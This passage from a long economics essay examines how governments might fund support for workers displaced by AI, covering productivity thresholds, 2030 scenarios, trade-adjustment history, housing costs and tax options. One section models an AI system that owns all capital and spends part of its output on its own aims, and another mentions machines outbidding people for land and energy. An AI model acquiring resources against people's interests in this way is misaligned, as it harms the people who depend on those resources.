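For comparison, federal, state and local governments together spent about 36 percent of GDP in 2024. After ten years of 5 percent growth, the no-AI path would cost more than that, and the country would still have to pay for schools, hospitals and an army. A poverty floor looks affordable in every column, though it would be a large new expense at first. None of the figures account for things like city land, which growth cannot make more plentiful.

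### How productive AI would have to be

A rich economy doesn't guarantee that its government can collect the money. In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2025) asks how productive AI must become before the public share of the income from it could fund a basic income without other taxes. He calls the income from AI "AI rents", but the term covers all income from AI capital, including ordinary returns on investment.

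In his model, machines do some of the economy's tasks and people do the rest. AI creates no new tasks or jobs, which makes the model deliberately cautious. Nayebi sets the other parameters mostly from American data:

- The basic income costs 11 percent of GDP, enough for $12,000 a year for every adult. This is a gross cost.
- The public share of AI income is 14.5 percent, based on what the federal corporate income tax actually collects.
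- Operating costs, including computing, energy, safety and compliance, use up 60 percent of AI income before the government takes its share. Nayebi treats this figure as very uncertain.
- Machines can do 42 percent of tasks.
- The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.66. A value below 1 means that plenty of one thing makes up poorly for a shortage of another, as when a hospital has excellent software but too few nurses.
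- The capital stock is about 3.3 times yearly GDP. This follows from saving 22 percent of output, losing 5.6 percent of capital a year to wear and tear, and growing by 1.1 percent a year.
- General productivity is about 7 percent above its 2017 level, which makes little difference to the result.

The remaining unknown is how much more productive AI must be than earlier automation at the tasks machines can do. Out of every $100 of income from automated capital, $60 goes on operating costs and the government takes 14.5 percent of the other $40, or $5.80. Raising 11 percent of GDP this way requires capital income equal to 190 percent of GDP. The model's equations put this income at about 14 percent of GDP before AI, so it has to grow between 13 and 14 times. In the model, it rises roughly as productivity to the power of 1.5, so Nayebi's threshold is a 5.6-fold increase in productivity.

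Raising the public share from 14.5 percent to a third lowers the threshold to 3.2. Doubling the public share always cuts the threshold by about 37 percent, so going from a third to two-thirds would lower it only to about 2. Nayebi concludes that raising a low public share to a moderate one matters more than nationalising AI companies. Using national tax rates as rough estimates of the public share, he gets thresholds of 7.7 for the United Arab Emirates, 5.0 for Singapore, 4.4 for Sweden and 3.5 for Japan. He warns that the Emirates and Singapore also collect money through state investment funds, which tax rates leave out.

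Other assumptions affect the threshold less. It ranges from 4.8 to 7.6 with operating costs between 50 and 75 percent, and from 4.9 to 6.4 across plausible values for the elasticity. A smaller transfer of 5 percent of GDP requires a 3.3-fold productivity gain at the present public share, or a 1.9-fold gain if that share is a third. Market concentration lowers the threshold because it leaves larger profits to share, although Nayebi does not recommend monopoly for that reason.

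The headline threshold of 5.6 implies capital income of 190 percent of GDP, which is impossible. Even if the owners of capital received all national income, the government would collect only 5.8 percent of GDP at the present public share, about half of what the basic income costs. At a public share of one-third, the capital income required is 83 percent of GDP, which is possible. The required capital income is less than GDP only if the public share is above 27.5 percent, and of the four countries just mentioned, only Japan's is. The model's production equation is also odd because, with an elasticity below 1, more productive AI *reduces* output from a given amount of capital and labour, whereas people expect AI to increase it.

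The thresholds are therefore a poor guide to how capable AI needs to be. The budget arithmetic is more useful and doesn't depend on the production equation. If operating costs stay at 60 percent and the public share stays at 14.5 percent, AI income alone can't fund this basic income, however much AI improves. The 60 percent may be too high for a whole economy, though, since an AI company's computing bill is partly income for chipmakers and cloud providers, whom a government can also tax. With costs at 25 percent, the government could collect at most 10.9 percent of GDP at the present public share, which is almost enough to fund the basic income.

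### Unequal losses behind the totals

Calculations for workers as a group can miss very large losses. Tabarrok acknowledges that his totals are compatible with enormous churn and big losses in particular occupations. In the example from Jackson and Kanik's model, the competing workers' wages halve and the engineers' wages double, so total wages rise by 25 percent and Tabarrok's formula gives no transfer. Yet half the workforce has lost half its pay, and making up the loss takes 20 percent of GDP. "None" in Tabarrok's table means only that the winners among workers gained at least as much as the losers lost, which is the Kaldor-Hicks test again.

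Most people could also miss out on the gains even if nobody lost a job. In one scenario from Dynan and colleagues, AI makes GDP about 16 percent larger after 30 years, but all the extra income goes to the top fifth of the income distribution. The other four-fifths are no poorer than they would have been without AI, so a government that aimed only to keep incomes at that level would not need to pay them anything.

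Retraining would reduce the number of people who need support, but it might not help those who don't retrain. In Jackson and Kanik's model, while AI is spreading through the economy, the ratio of engineers' wages to the wages of workers who compete with AI doesn't depend on how many of each there are. If translators retrain as engineers, engineers' wages fall. That makes AI cheaper to build, which lowers the remaining translators' wages too.

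Even a government that raised the full amount would have to decide how to divide it. After ten years of 10 percent growth, American GDP per person would rise from about $86,000 to $223,000, and the 28 percent of GDP needed for the no-AI path would come to about $63,000 per person. With equal payments, the bus driver would get slightly more than the $61,000 she would have earned, and a family of four would get $252,000. A surgeon who would have earned $400,000 would lose most of it. Payments in proportion to old wages would give both of them what they would have earned without AI, but the government would pay the surgeon more than six times as much as the driver when neither of them works. Someone who leaves school after the jobs have gone would have no old wage on which to base a payment.

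## Checking when and where growth does not make support cheap

Support for displaced workers gets cheaper as the economy grows, but a bus driver who loses her job this year can't wait ten years for the growth. Growth also leaves some things expensive. A country could become very rich in software, clothes and cars while flats and home care cost more than ever.

### Jobs can go before the savings come

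Suppose a bus company employs 1,000 drivers at $50,000 a year each, and driving software first goes on sale at $49,000 a year per driver replaced. The company switches to save $1,000 per driver. The drivers together lose $50 million a year, and the company gains $1 million. If the government took the entire saving and shared it among the drivers, each would get 2 percent of their old pay.

The other $49,000 becomes income for software firms, chipmakers and power companies, and the government can tax some of that too. But the chips, electricity and engineers' time used for driving software can't be used for anything else. If the drivers find no other work, the country has used those resources to replace people who now produce nothing, and its total output may fall.

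The company saves more as the software gets cheaper, so how much the government must borrow depends on how fast the software's cost falls. Suppose the government guarantees each driver $30,000 a year and collects everything the company saves. If the cost halves every year, the savings cover the guarantee from the third year on. The government has to borrow $33.5 million before then and, ignoring interest, can repay it all in the fifth year. If the cost falls by only 10 percent a year, the savings don't cover the guarantee until the tenth year, and by then the debt is about $120 million.

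This example is probably too gloomy for a whole economy. Data centres take time to build, so suppliers couldn't replace every driver in the country as soon as software became slightly cheaper than a driver. By the time most drivers had lost their jobs, the software would probably cost much less than a driver's wage. Some drivers would also find other jobs.

Drivers could also accept pay cuts to keep their jobs, and their pay would then fall with the software's cost. If pay fell to $40,000, each driver would lose $10,000 and the company would save $10,000, so the saving would always be just enough to cover the loss. The gap between losses and savings therefore exists largely because wages don't fall, and employers rarely cut the pay of staff they keep.

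### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the whole American economy. Its model, published by the Anthropic Institute, divides jobs into two groups. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) employ 62 percent of workers. The second group is all other jobs, such as construction and home care. In the model, AI does not directly affect these jobs before 2030.

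Jobs consist of tasks, and AI can either help a worker do a task faster or do the task alone. When AI does it alone, all the wages for that task go to the owners of capital instead, even if the switch saves little money. Cognitive workers who lose their jobs then look for work, mostly in physical jobs. This takes time because a software engineer, for example, has to retrain to become an electrician.

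The split of the gains between wages and profits depends on how easily the economy can add machines. If companies can build as many data centres as they like at the usual return, competition passes the gains on and the average wage rises. If building is slow, the owners of existing machines keep more of the gains, and the average wage can fall.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
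| Share of work tasks done by or with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with the no-AI path | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% at the start) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages compared with the no-AI path | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with the no-AI path | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
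| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI more than doubles productivity on the tasks it reaches, does 90 percent of them without a worker, and creates no new tasks for people. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and cognitive workers' total pay is 31 percent lower than it would have been without AI. Other workers gain nearly as much as cognitive workers lose, so workers' total income is almost exactly the same as it would be without AI, and Tabarrok's formula would give a transfer of roughly zero. All the extra growth goes to the owners of capital.

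Keeping cognitive workers as well off as they would have been without AI would cost about 9 percent of GDP, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare combined. Everyone else would still be more than 20 percent better off than without AI. Korinek and colleagues add that no government has ever made transfers of that size in response to a new technology.

Displacement by a less capable AI could be harder to cushion. Korinek and colleagues also model a case in which AI is as capable and widely used as in the substantial scenario but as disruptive as in the extreme one, and in which capital is slow to build. GDP ends up 7.2 percent above the no-AI path, and compensating cognitive workers takes 84 percent of that gain, compared with a little over a third in the extreme scenario. The transfer is smaller, at under 6 percent of GDP, but it leaves little of the gain for anyone else, so the people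 paying would have little reason to welcome either the technology or the tax.

The losses could also come as lower wages or as unemployment, depending on how quickly wages adjust. If cognitive wages adjust freely in the extreme scenario, they fall 42 percent below the no-AI path, but unemployment among cognitive workers barely rises. If wages adjust very slowly, they stay slightly above that path, but 24 percent of cognitive workers have no job. A scheme that pays only the unemployed would work reasonably well if wages adjust very slowly, but it would miss nearly all of the loss if they adjust freely.

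Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. Their model probably understates individual losses, because workers in it who change occupation immediately earn the full wage of the new one. It also leaves out recessions and rapid progress in robotics.

### American data in late 2026

Finance, insurance, information and business services in the United States have lost jobs since late 2022 while their output kept growing, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026). Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that by November the country had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

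Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and a group called RAISE US, who produced the 1.5 million figure, think employers never hired most of the missing workers. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, but that share hardly changed in the economy as a whole. They also mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

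Workers' share of business output outside farming was 52.7 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) puts pay and benefits at 49.6 percent of the whole economy's income. Both figures are below the 60 percent in the models because they define labour income more narrowly or cover different parts of the economy. The decline began long before today's AI, from a business share of 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026).

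Productivity growth has not risen sharply to match. Output per hour rose by 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, compared with an average of 2.2 percent a year since 1947. It grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter alone, but one quarter is weak evidence of a lasting change. Real hourly pay rose by 0.7 percent over the year, while nonfinancial companies' profit per unit of output rose by 18.7 percent.

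Weak office hiring, ordinary productivity growth and a falling pay share are roughly what we would expect to see in the early gap between job losses and savings, but high interest rates and earlier overhiring might produce the same pattern. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, describes a Wall Street Journal survey in which prominent economists split almost evenly on whether AI was already reducing employment. It also mentions research by Ramp and Revelio Labs that found firms adopting AI take on more staff, including juniors. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios can't settle the matter yet because they hardly differ before 2028.

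### What happened to workers displaced by trade

If new wealth does lag behind job losses, displaced workers will need help in the meantime. The United States tried for about sixty years to help people who lost their jobs to imports. Its Trade Adjustment Assistance programme paid for training, job-search services, and income support during training (Congressional Research Service, *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers*, 2022). Politicians also hoped the programme would make people hurt by freer trade willing to accept it.

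To get Trade Adjustment Assistance, workers had to apply as a group and prove that they had lost their jobs because of foreign trade. WITA's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2024), from a Washington trade association, describes a long government review with no short-term support for workers while they waited, followed by more steps at a state agency. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) concludes that the programme failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for.

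Economists disagree about how much Trade Adjustment Assistance helped the workers it did reach. Muhlhausen (2013), in *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, read the evaluations up to then as finding no gain in earnings from the training. But simple comparisons are unreliable, because workers who enter a programme may differ from those who don't. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* avoids this problem by comparing similar workers who got different decisions because of luck in which investigator handled their case, since some approved far more petitions than others. Over the next ten years, the approved workers earned noticeably more in total, though their yearly advantage faded.

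The programme also offered some older workers wage insurance, which covers part of the difference when a new job pays less than the old one. Hyman and Kovak found that eligible workers were at first more likely to have jobs than ineligible workers, but that this lead disappeared in the longer run and their earnings ended up equal or slightly lower. So wage insurance seems to have got people back to work sooner without raising their eventual earnings, which would be useful if displacement by AI were temporary.

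Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse in July 2022. The Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program: Impacts of Program Termination* (2025) counts 1,147 pending petitions, covering 192,296 workers, that officials could no longer investigate. In March 2026, House members introduced a bill to revive the programme, *H.R. 7805* (2026).

A similar programme for AI would have even more trouble identifying the right people. Factory workers could at least point to a rival's imports, but a graduate who can't find work at a law firm hasn't lost a job and can't prove that software was the reason. Paying everyone whose income falls below some level would avoid this problem but cost more. Payments could also start automatically when unemployment rises, although unemployment figures might not count a graduate who has given up looking.

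### Goods that growth does not make plentiful

Even after growth arrives, it may not lower the price of everything a displaced worker needs. Robot factories could make clothes, furniture and cars very cheaply, but they can't make more land in the middle of a city, so when people get richer they mostly bid up its price. Companies can add power plants and transmission lines, but building them takes years. Some goods, such as the flat with the best view, are valuable because few people can have them, so growth can't provide them to everybody.

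Human care gets more expensive for a different reason, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. A care worker can look after about as many people today as thirty years ago, but when other employers raise pay because their workers produce more, care homes have to raise pay too or lose staff. The effect would be severe in the extreme scenario for 2030, where wages outside cognitive work, including those of home-care workers and childminders, end up a third higher than they would have been without AI. Full displacement could reverse it, since people with no other way to earn money might offer care cheaply, though generous support would give them less reason to.

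AI also competes directly with people for scarce resources. Kulveit and colleagues fear that machines could outbid people for land and energy. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz made an earlier version of this argument in 2019. They argued that advanced AI could bring back the world of Thomas Malthus, who thought that population would grow until it pressed against the food supply. In Korinek and Stiglitz's version, the growing population is one of machines, which need land, energy and materials. Human wages fall because machines do the work more cheaply, and the cost of living rises because machines use the same resources people need.

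Suppose a field grows wheat for ten people and brings its owner $500 a year. A data centre operator offers $5,000 a year to cover the field with solar panels. The owner will keep growing wheat only if the ten people each pay $450 more. They could easily afford that if they shared in the new wealth. If they lived on shrinking wages, or on a benefit set before the price rose, they might not be able to, and the country would then produce less food while its GDP went up.

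Spending on AI is already large enough to affect other buyers. Windfall Trust cites a paper by Jessica and Jonathan Wachter estimating that the five largest cloud companies' capital spending will rise from about $380 billion in 2025 to $1.09 trillion in 2027, about 19 percent of American private investment in buildings, equipment and software. Most of this money buys computing equipment, and data centres still take up very little land. For now, AI companies compete with other buyers mainly for electricity and chips, and their demand would have to grow enormously before it threatened anyone's access to food.

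### A budget with cheap goods and expensive housing

Housing could cause trouble long before that. Suppose the bus driver spends $40,000 a year after tax. Then the price of goods falls by 90 percent, rents triple, and the prices of care and other personal services stay the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $14,000 | $42,000 |
| Food, clothes, car and other goods | $16,000 | $1,600 |
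| Care and other personal services | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | $40,000 | $53,600 |

She needs 34 percent more money to live exactly as before, even though the prices of most things in the shops have fallen sharply. With the same $40,000, she could rent a flat two-thirds the size and keep everything else, which is a real but bearable loss. If she owned her flat outright, her costs would fall from $26,000 to $11,600, so owning a home would protect her better than most benefits could.

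Adjusting the driver's benefit by an ordinary price index could make her worse off. Suppose a richer household spends $30,000 on rent, $120,000 on goods and $50,000 on services, for a total of $200,000. The same price changes would cut its costs to $152,000. A price index gives more weight to people who spend more, so an index covering these two households would fall 14 percent. A government that used it to adjust the driver's $40,000 benefit would cut her benefit to about $34,300, even though her old way of life would now cost $53,600.

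A national scheme also becomes more expensive if recipients' living costs outpace general prices. After ten years of 5 percent growth, preserving today's living standard under full displacement would take 37 percent of GDP if those costs tracked general prices. It would take about 49 percent if everyone's costs rose 34 percent relative to general prices, like the driver's.

### How far cheaper building, cheap energy and land taxes would help

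Rents might never triple, because robots could build homes, not just cars. Suppose $8,000 of the driver's $14,000 rent pays for the building and $6,000 for the land under it. If construction costs fell by three-quarters, the building part would drop to $2,000, and the land part would have to rise almost sevenfold for her rent to triple to $42,000. Taller buildings, where planning rules allowed them, would spread the cost of land over more flats.

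People who no longer work also have less need to live near jobs. Much of the price of city land comes from what people can earn there, and there is plenty of cheap land elsewhere. A displaced driver could move to a small town if she were willing to leave her friends and perhaps her doctor. But in the extreme scenario for 2030, builders are among the workers whose wages rise by a third, so new homes could become more expensive before robots made them cheaper.

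People also have small physical needs. A person's body runs on about 100 watts, so a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as ten million human bodies. Growing the food takes far more energy than that, mostly sunlight, and currently about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. Even so, if all eight billion people used energy at the rate Americans do now, the total would be less than a thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. An economy rich enough to build huge numbers of machines could easily set aside enough for everyone to live on.

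That is a strong reply to the idea that humans would *have* to go hungry, but it doesn't guarantee that they would get their share. Even a small need costs money to meet, and someone with no income can't outbid a data centre for a single field. The danger Korinek and Stiglitz describe is greatest for people whose support is fixed in dollars or tied to a general price index. It is much smaller for people who own land, receive a fixed share of national income, or have a legal right to a home and food whatever these cost.

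If the driver pays $28,000 more in rent because land has become scarce, a landowner receives $28,000 more for doing nothing. The government could tax the value of land but not the buildings on it, which wouldn't cause a shortage because landowners can't respond by making less land. But to protect tenants completely, it would have to take nearly the whole increase, and landowners would probably resist. In 1903, the British government paid Irish landlords a bonus to get them to sell their land to their tenants.

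## Raising the money when wages are no longer the tax base

A land tax could raise part of the money for a cushion, but modern governments get much of their revenue from taxing people's work. The OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) reports that its 38 mostly rich member countries collected an average of 33.7 percent of GDP in tax in 2023. Social security contributions, which employers and workers pay on wages, raised 8.8 percent of GDP, and corporate taxes raised 3.8 percent. A companion chapter covering fewer countries (OECD, 2025) estimates that income tax on employees' wages raised another 6 percent, while personal income tax on dividends, rents and other capital income raised only 0.5 percent. If workers receive 60 percent of national income and owners of capital 40 percent, workers earn one and a half times as much as owners but, on these figures, pay more than three times as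 much tax.

The United States gets 63.5 percent of its tax revenue from personal income tax and social contributions, compared with an OECD average of 49 percent. It gets another 8.6 percent from corporate tax. It has no value-added tax (VAT), a tax on spending that brings in a fifth of revenue in the average OECD country.

Taxes made up 35.1 percent of the cost of employing an average single worker in the OECD in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026). At that rate, a government collects $17,550 when a bus company spends $50,000 a year on a driver. If the company spends the $50,000 on driving software instead, and the money becomes income for owners of capital that is taxed at 15 percent, the government collects $7,500. The country is as rich as before, but the government collects $10,050 less a year and has an unemployed driver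 to support.

### How a wage tax runs out

Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out what governments should tax instead as AI takes over more of the economy. They begin with the most that a tax on wages could ever raise:

Maximum revenue as a share of output = labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share)

The labour share limits how much a wage tax can raise, because a government can't collect more from wages than workers earn. Actual revenue will be below that limit because people work less when tax takes more of their pay. ε measures how strongly they react. If ε is 0.5, a 10 percent cut in take-home pay makes people work about 5 percent less.

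With ε at 0.5 and a labour share of 60 percent, the tax rate on wages that raises the most money is 77 percent, and it brings in 46 percent of output. If the labour share falls to 20 percent, the best rate rises to 91 percent but brings in only 18 percent of output. At a labour share of 5 percent, even a 98 percent tax raises less than 5 percent of output. The best rate rises because output comes to hardly depend on labour. When people work less, their hourly pay goes up almost enough to leave total wages unchanged, so a high rate shrinks the tax base less. Revenue still falls as a share of output because wages make up less of it.

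This result is about shares of national income, so the tax on wages could still bring in more dollars each year if the economy grows fast. That revenue might pay for a poverty floor, but not for benefits set at a fixed share of national income.

### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood's main replacement for the wage tax is a tax on consumption. A constant tax on consumption has the same effect as a constant tax on wages plus a one-off tax on the capital people already own. With a 25 percent consumption tax, $100 of goods costs $125, so a fifth of what people spend goes to the government, whether the money came from a wage or an inheritance.

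Owners of capital can't escape a consumption tax by waiting to spend. Suppose an heir has $1 million in shares and sells them after they have doubled in value. When the heir spends the $2 million, $400,000 goes in tax and $1.6 million pays for goods. If the government had taken 20 percent at the start, the remaining $800,000 would have doubled to the same $1.6 million. A consumption tax therefore gives the heir no reason to spend now instead of investing.

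A yearly tax on investment returns does give people such a reason. If shares return 5 percent a year and the government takes a fifth of that, the owner keeps 4 percent. The owner has about 1 percent less than without the tax after one year, and 25 percent less after 30 years. The tax falls hardest on people who leave their money invested, and the economy needs that investment to grow. Korinek and Lockwood show that, in their basic model, a government can always replace a tax on ordinary investment returns with a consumption tax that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off.

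A one-off tax on existing capital would be just as efficient in theory, but investors would call it confiscation and expect the government to do it again. A consumption tax reaches the same wealth less visibly, although an unexpected increase still taxes existing savings.

Consumption taxes on their own take a larger share of income from poor people, who spend nearly everything they get. Korinek and Lockwood therefore pair the tax with an equal payment to everyone. With a 25 percent tax and a payment of $10,000, someone who buys $20,000 of goods pays $5,000 in tax and comes out $5,000 ahead. Someone who buys $400,000 of goods pays $100,000 in tax and ends up $90,000 behind.

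Consumption tax rates would have to be high. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that replacing every American tax with a single consumption tax would take a rate of about 37.5 percent, since taxes raise about a quarter of GDP and people consume about two-thirds of their income. Under full displacement, after ten years of 10 percent growth, the no-AI path would cost another 28 percent of GDP, which by the same rough arithmetic would raise the rate to about 80 percent. Recipients would pay the tax too, so their payments would have to be larger still to buy the same things. Such high rates would give people good reason to trade for cash, shop abroad or do more for themselves at home. If evasion limits how high a consumption tax can go, Korinek and Lockwood accept some tax on ordinary investment returns as a fallback.

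### Taxing AI capital that nobody spends

A consumption tax taxes wealth only when somebody spends it. Suppose the founder of an AI company has $100 billion, buys $50 million of goods a year and reinvests everything else. A 25 percent consumption tax would collect $12.5 million a year, or 0.0125 percent of the fortune. The tax would also raise little if AI systems controlled capital and used it to build more data centres. The economy could then grow enormously while almost none of the growth was taxable consumption.

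Korinek and Lockwood model the extreme case, in which an AI system owns all the capital. Each year it uses part of what the capital produces for its own purposes, and the government taxes the rest. People live on the tax revenue. Whatever is left after the tax becomes next year's capital, so taxing more now leaves less capital to grow.

In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate equals people's discount rate, which is how much less they value consumption for each year they have to wait. Economists commonly put this at around 4 percent, so $100 next year is worth about as much as $96 now. The AI's productivity and aims don't affect the best tax rate.

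The 4 percent tax is heavier than it sounds because it applies to the whole stock of capital. If $100 of capital grows to $120 over a year, the tax takes $4.80, or 24 percent of the growth. If it grows only to $105, the tax takes $4.20, or 84 percent of the growth. American capital is worth about 3.3 times yearly GDP in Nayebi's model, so a 4 percent tax on all of it would raise about 13 percent of GDP. That would be enough to fund the no-AI path after twenty years of 10 percent growth, but not after ten years.

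The 4 percent rate also depends on how willing people are to wait for future wealth. Under a standard assumption that makes them less patient, and with capital growing by 20 percent a year before tax, Korinek and Lockwood get a best rate of about 11 percent. If $100 of capital grows to $120 in the first year, an 11 percent tax raises $13.20 and a 4 percent tax raises $4.80. The higher tax raises more each year for 14 years. After that, the lower tax raises more because it has left more capital to grow. People who have just lost their jobs might reasonably prefer the higher rate.

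The harvesting result depends on a government being able to make an AI system that owns everything pay tax, which is a very large assumption. The case of a few human owners who hardly spend anything is more realistic, and existing corporate taxes give governments a starting point. But a harvesting tax would have to fall on ordinary returns, which corporate taxes are mostly designed to exempt by letting firms deduct interest and the falling value of their equipment.

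### Four American budgets

Dynan and colleagues estimate how AI would affect US federal debt in four scenarios, assuming current policies continue. The Congressional Budget Office expects the debt to rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent after 30 years. In all four scenarios, debt is lower than that forecast but still higher than today.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Reduction in the number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, compared with forecast |
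|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everybody, in proportion to income | 39% of GDP lower |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth, through wages and capital | 49% lower |
| Jobs go and new ones appear | 0.5 points | 2% | The top fifth, through wages and capital | 49% lower |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 49% lower |
| Capital wins, but gains are shared with labour | 1 point | 6% | The top fifth, through wages and capital | 94% lower |

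Rising inequality helps the budget because rich people pay higher tax rates. Households pay an average federal tax rate of 20.6 percent, while the top fifth pay 25.9 percent. In the capital-wins scenario, AI adds twice as much to growth as it does in the scenario where inequality rises, yet the debt improves by the same amount. If the extra income went to both labour and capital within the top fifth, debt would end up at 81 percent of GDP instead of 126 percent.

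The difference comes from the tax rate on capital, which Dynan and colleagues build up in steps.

- New investments that earn just enough to be worth making face a tax rate of about 6 percent on equipment and 21 percent on buildings, or roughly 10 percent overall.
- Profits above that level, and income from existing assets, face the 21 percent corporate tax. Shareholders then pay about 9 percent on what remains, because they can put off selling their shares and their heirs can avoid tax on past gains. Together these taxes take 28 percent.
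- If AI income is half of each kind, the average rate is 19 percent.
- An allowance for tax evasion lowers it to 15 percent.

When AI adds $100 to the incomes of the top fifth, the Treasury gets $25.90 if the money comes through the usual mix of wages and capital, but $15 if it all comes through capital. The $15 figure depends heavily on the assumption that capital income is half unusually high profits and half ordinary returns. If AI income were all unusually high profits, the rate before evasion would be 28 percent, and capital would lose its tax advantage. Large AI profits may therefore be easier to tax than ordinary returns on data centres, whose cost companies can write off against tax.

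Dynan and colleagues mention a proposal by the tax scholar Zachary Liscow to raise more money from existing taxes, which would not require officials to decide what counts as AI. He would raise the top income tax rate and the corporate rate, and end the rule that lets heirs avoid tax on gains made before they inherited.

The scenarios also leave out any new support for displaced workers. Of the 39-point improvement when everyone gains, only 2 points come from tax revenue rising faster than GDP. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, find that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the yearly deficit by about 5 percent of GDP by 2036, but that effects particular to AI, such as longer lifespans, could cancel out more than half of that. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, has warned that AI could reduce federal revenue by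 moving income from labour to capital (Fortune, 2026). Fast growth also tends to push up interest rates, which makes the existing debt more expensive.

### Which taxes reach the income that grows

Proposals to tax AI differ in what they would tax, and some of the targets may not stay valuable for long. Growiec and colleagues compare the proposals using a model in which production needs both physical capital, including computer chips and robots, and instructions from people or AI software.

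As long as some essential tasks need people, human work stays scarce and keeps a large share of income. Once AI can do everything, physical capital becomes scarce instead. A bus company can copy its driving software onto a thousand buses at almost no cost, but it still has to buy the buses. In the long run, almost all income goes to the owners of machines, and the shares of workers and AI software shrink towards zero, though software's share could first rise steeply for a while.

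| Tax on | Does it reach the income that grows? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (AI chips and data centres) and robots | Yes, directly | Discourages building them, and companies can build abroad |
| Wealth | Yes, because wealth includes the machines | Valuing assets, and owners who leave |
| Consumption | Yes, if the owners spend their income | Misses income that owners or AI systems reinvest |
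| Land and energy | Partly, because machines need both | Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income today |
| Tokens | At first, then less and less | AI software becomes abundant |

Growiec and colleagues discuss wealth taxes together with other taxes on capital. A harvesting tax on human owners would be a wealth tax, and far heavier than what they pay now. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that California's billionaires paid individual income tax equal to 0.2 percent of their wealth a year from 2023 to 2025, a twentieth of the harvesting tax's 4 percent rate. An annual federal wealth tax might also be unconstitutional.

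The token tax performs worst in the long run, although the American bill would use it to pay for housing and child care. Early on, it could reduce inequality even more than a general capital tax, because few people own AI companies. Korinek and Lockwood view it more favorably, as long as it applies only to final customers and not to businesses that use AI to make something else. In that form, it is a consumption tax on AI services. The disagreement is partly about what a token tax falls on. Growiec and colleagues treat it as a tax on software, but the price of a chatbot subscription also has to cover the chips and electricity behind it, so a percentage tax on the subscription would collect something from the hardware as well.

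Growiec and colleagues differ more sharply from Korinek and Lockwood over taxing compute and robots. Growiec and colleagues favour these taxes because they are looking for policies that reduce inequality, and their model doesn't work out how much investment the taxes would discourage. Korinek and Lockwood count the lost investment, and they would not tax machines used in production until AI systems absorb so much output that consumption taxes stop working. A government that cares about both growth and inequality has good reason to tax consumption first and machines later, but it would need to notice when owners had largely stopped spending what they earned.

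A government could also collect the money before anybody builds the machines. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal to cap the production of robots and compute, auction permits to build them and share out the revenue. They think this would be harder for companies to evade than a tax on profits, especially if governments closely monitored production sites.

Some income is safe to tax at any stage. Economists call any return above what an investor needed to make an investment worthwhile *rent*. If a company would have built a data centre for a 6 percent return and earns 30 percent because it has no competitors, the extra 24 percentage points are rent. In principle, the government could take nearly all of that rent and companies would still build the next data centre. Land, radio spectrum and datasets that nobody can replicate earn rents too. In practice, rent is hard to distinguish from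 a reward for taking risks. A company that earns 30 percent may be the only one of ten to have succeeded, and if the government taxed it heavily without compensating the nine that failed, fewer companies would try next time.

### Capital that can leave

People rarely emigrate because of a tax rise, but a company can build its next data centre in another country or report its profits there. If one country raises capital taxes and others don't, Dynan and colleagues expect it to collect less revenue, and lose more growth, than it would if capital couldn't move. Growiec and colleagues expect tax havens and creative accounting to spread unless countries cooperate.

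Most OECD countries have cut their corporate tax rates substantially since the mid-1980s, yet average corporate tax revenue rose from 2.4 percent of GDP in 1990 to 3.8 percent in 2023. The Tax Foundation, an American research group, attributes part of the increase in reliance on corporate tax to newer OECD members, such as Colombia and Mexico, which depend on it heavily. The averages also include countries such as Ireland, which has long attracted multinational companies with low rates and gets 21.5 percent of its tax revenue from corporations. Governments have sustained corporate tax revenue partly by lowering rates, which is not much help to a government that needs to raise them.

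Taxes on things that stay put are harder to avoid. Nobody can move land, and an electricity meter records what a data centre uses. A consumption tax depends on where the customer lives, so an AI company can't avoid it by moving its servers. Growiec and colleagues mention that a levy on a company's shares could similarly be based on its sales in the country, to stop the company escaping it. Governments can also collect profits without relying on tax rates by owning shares.

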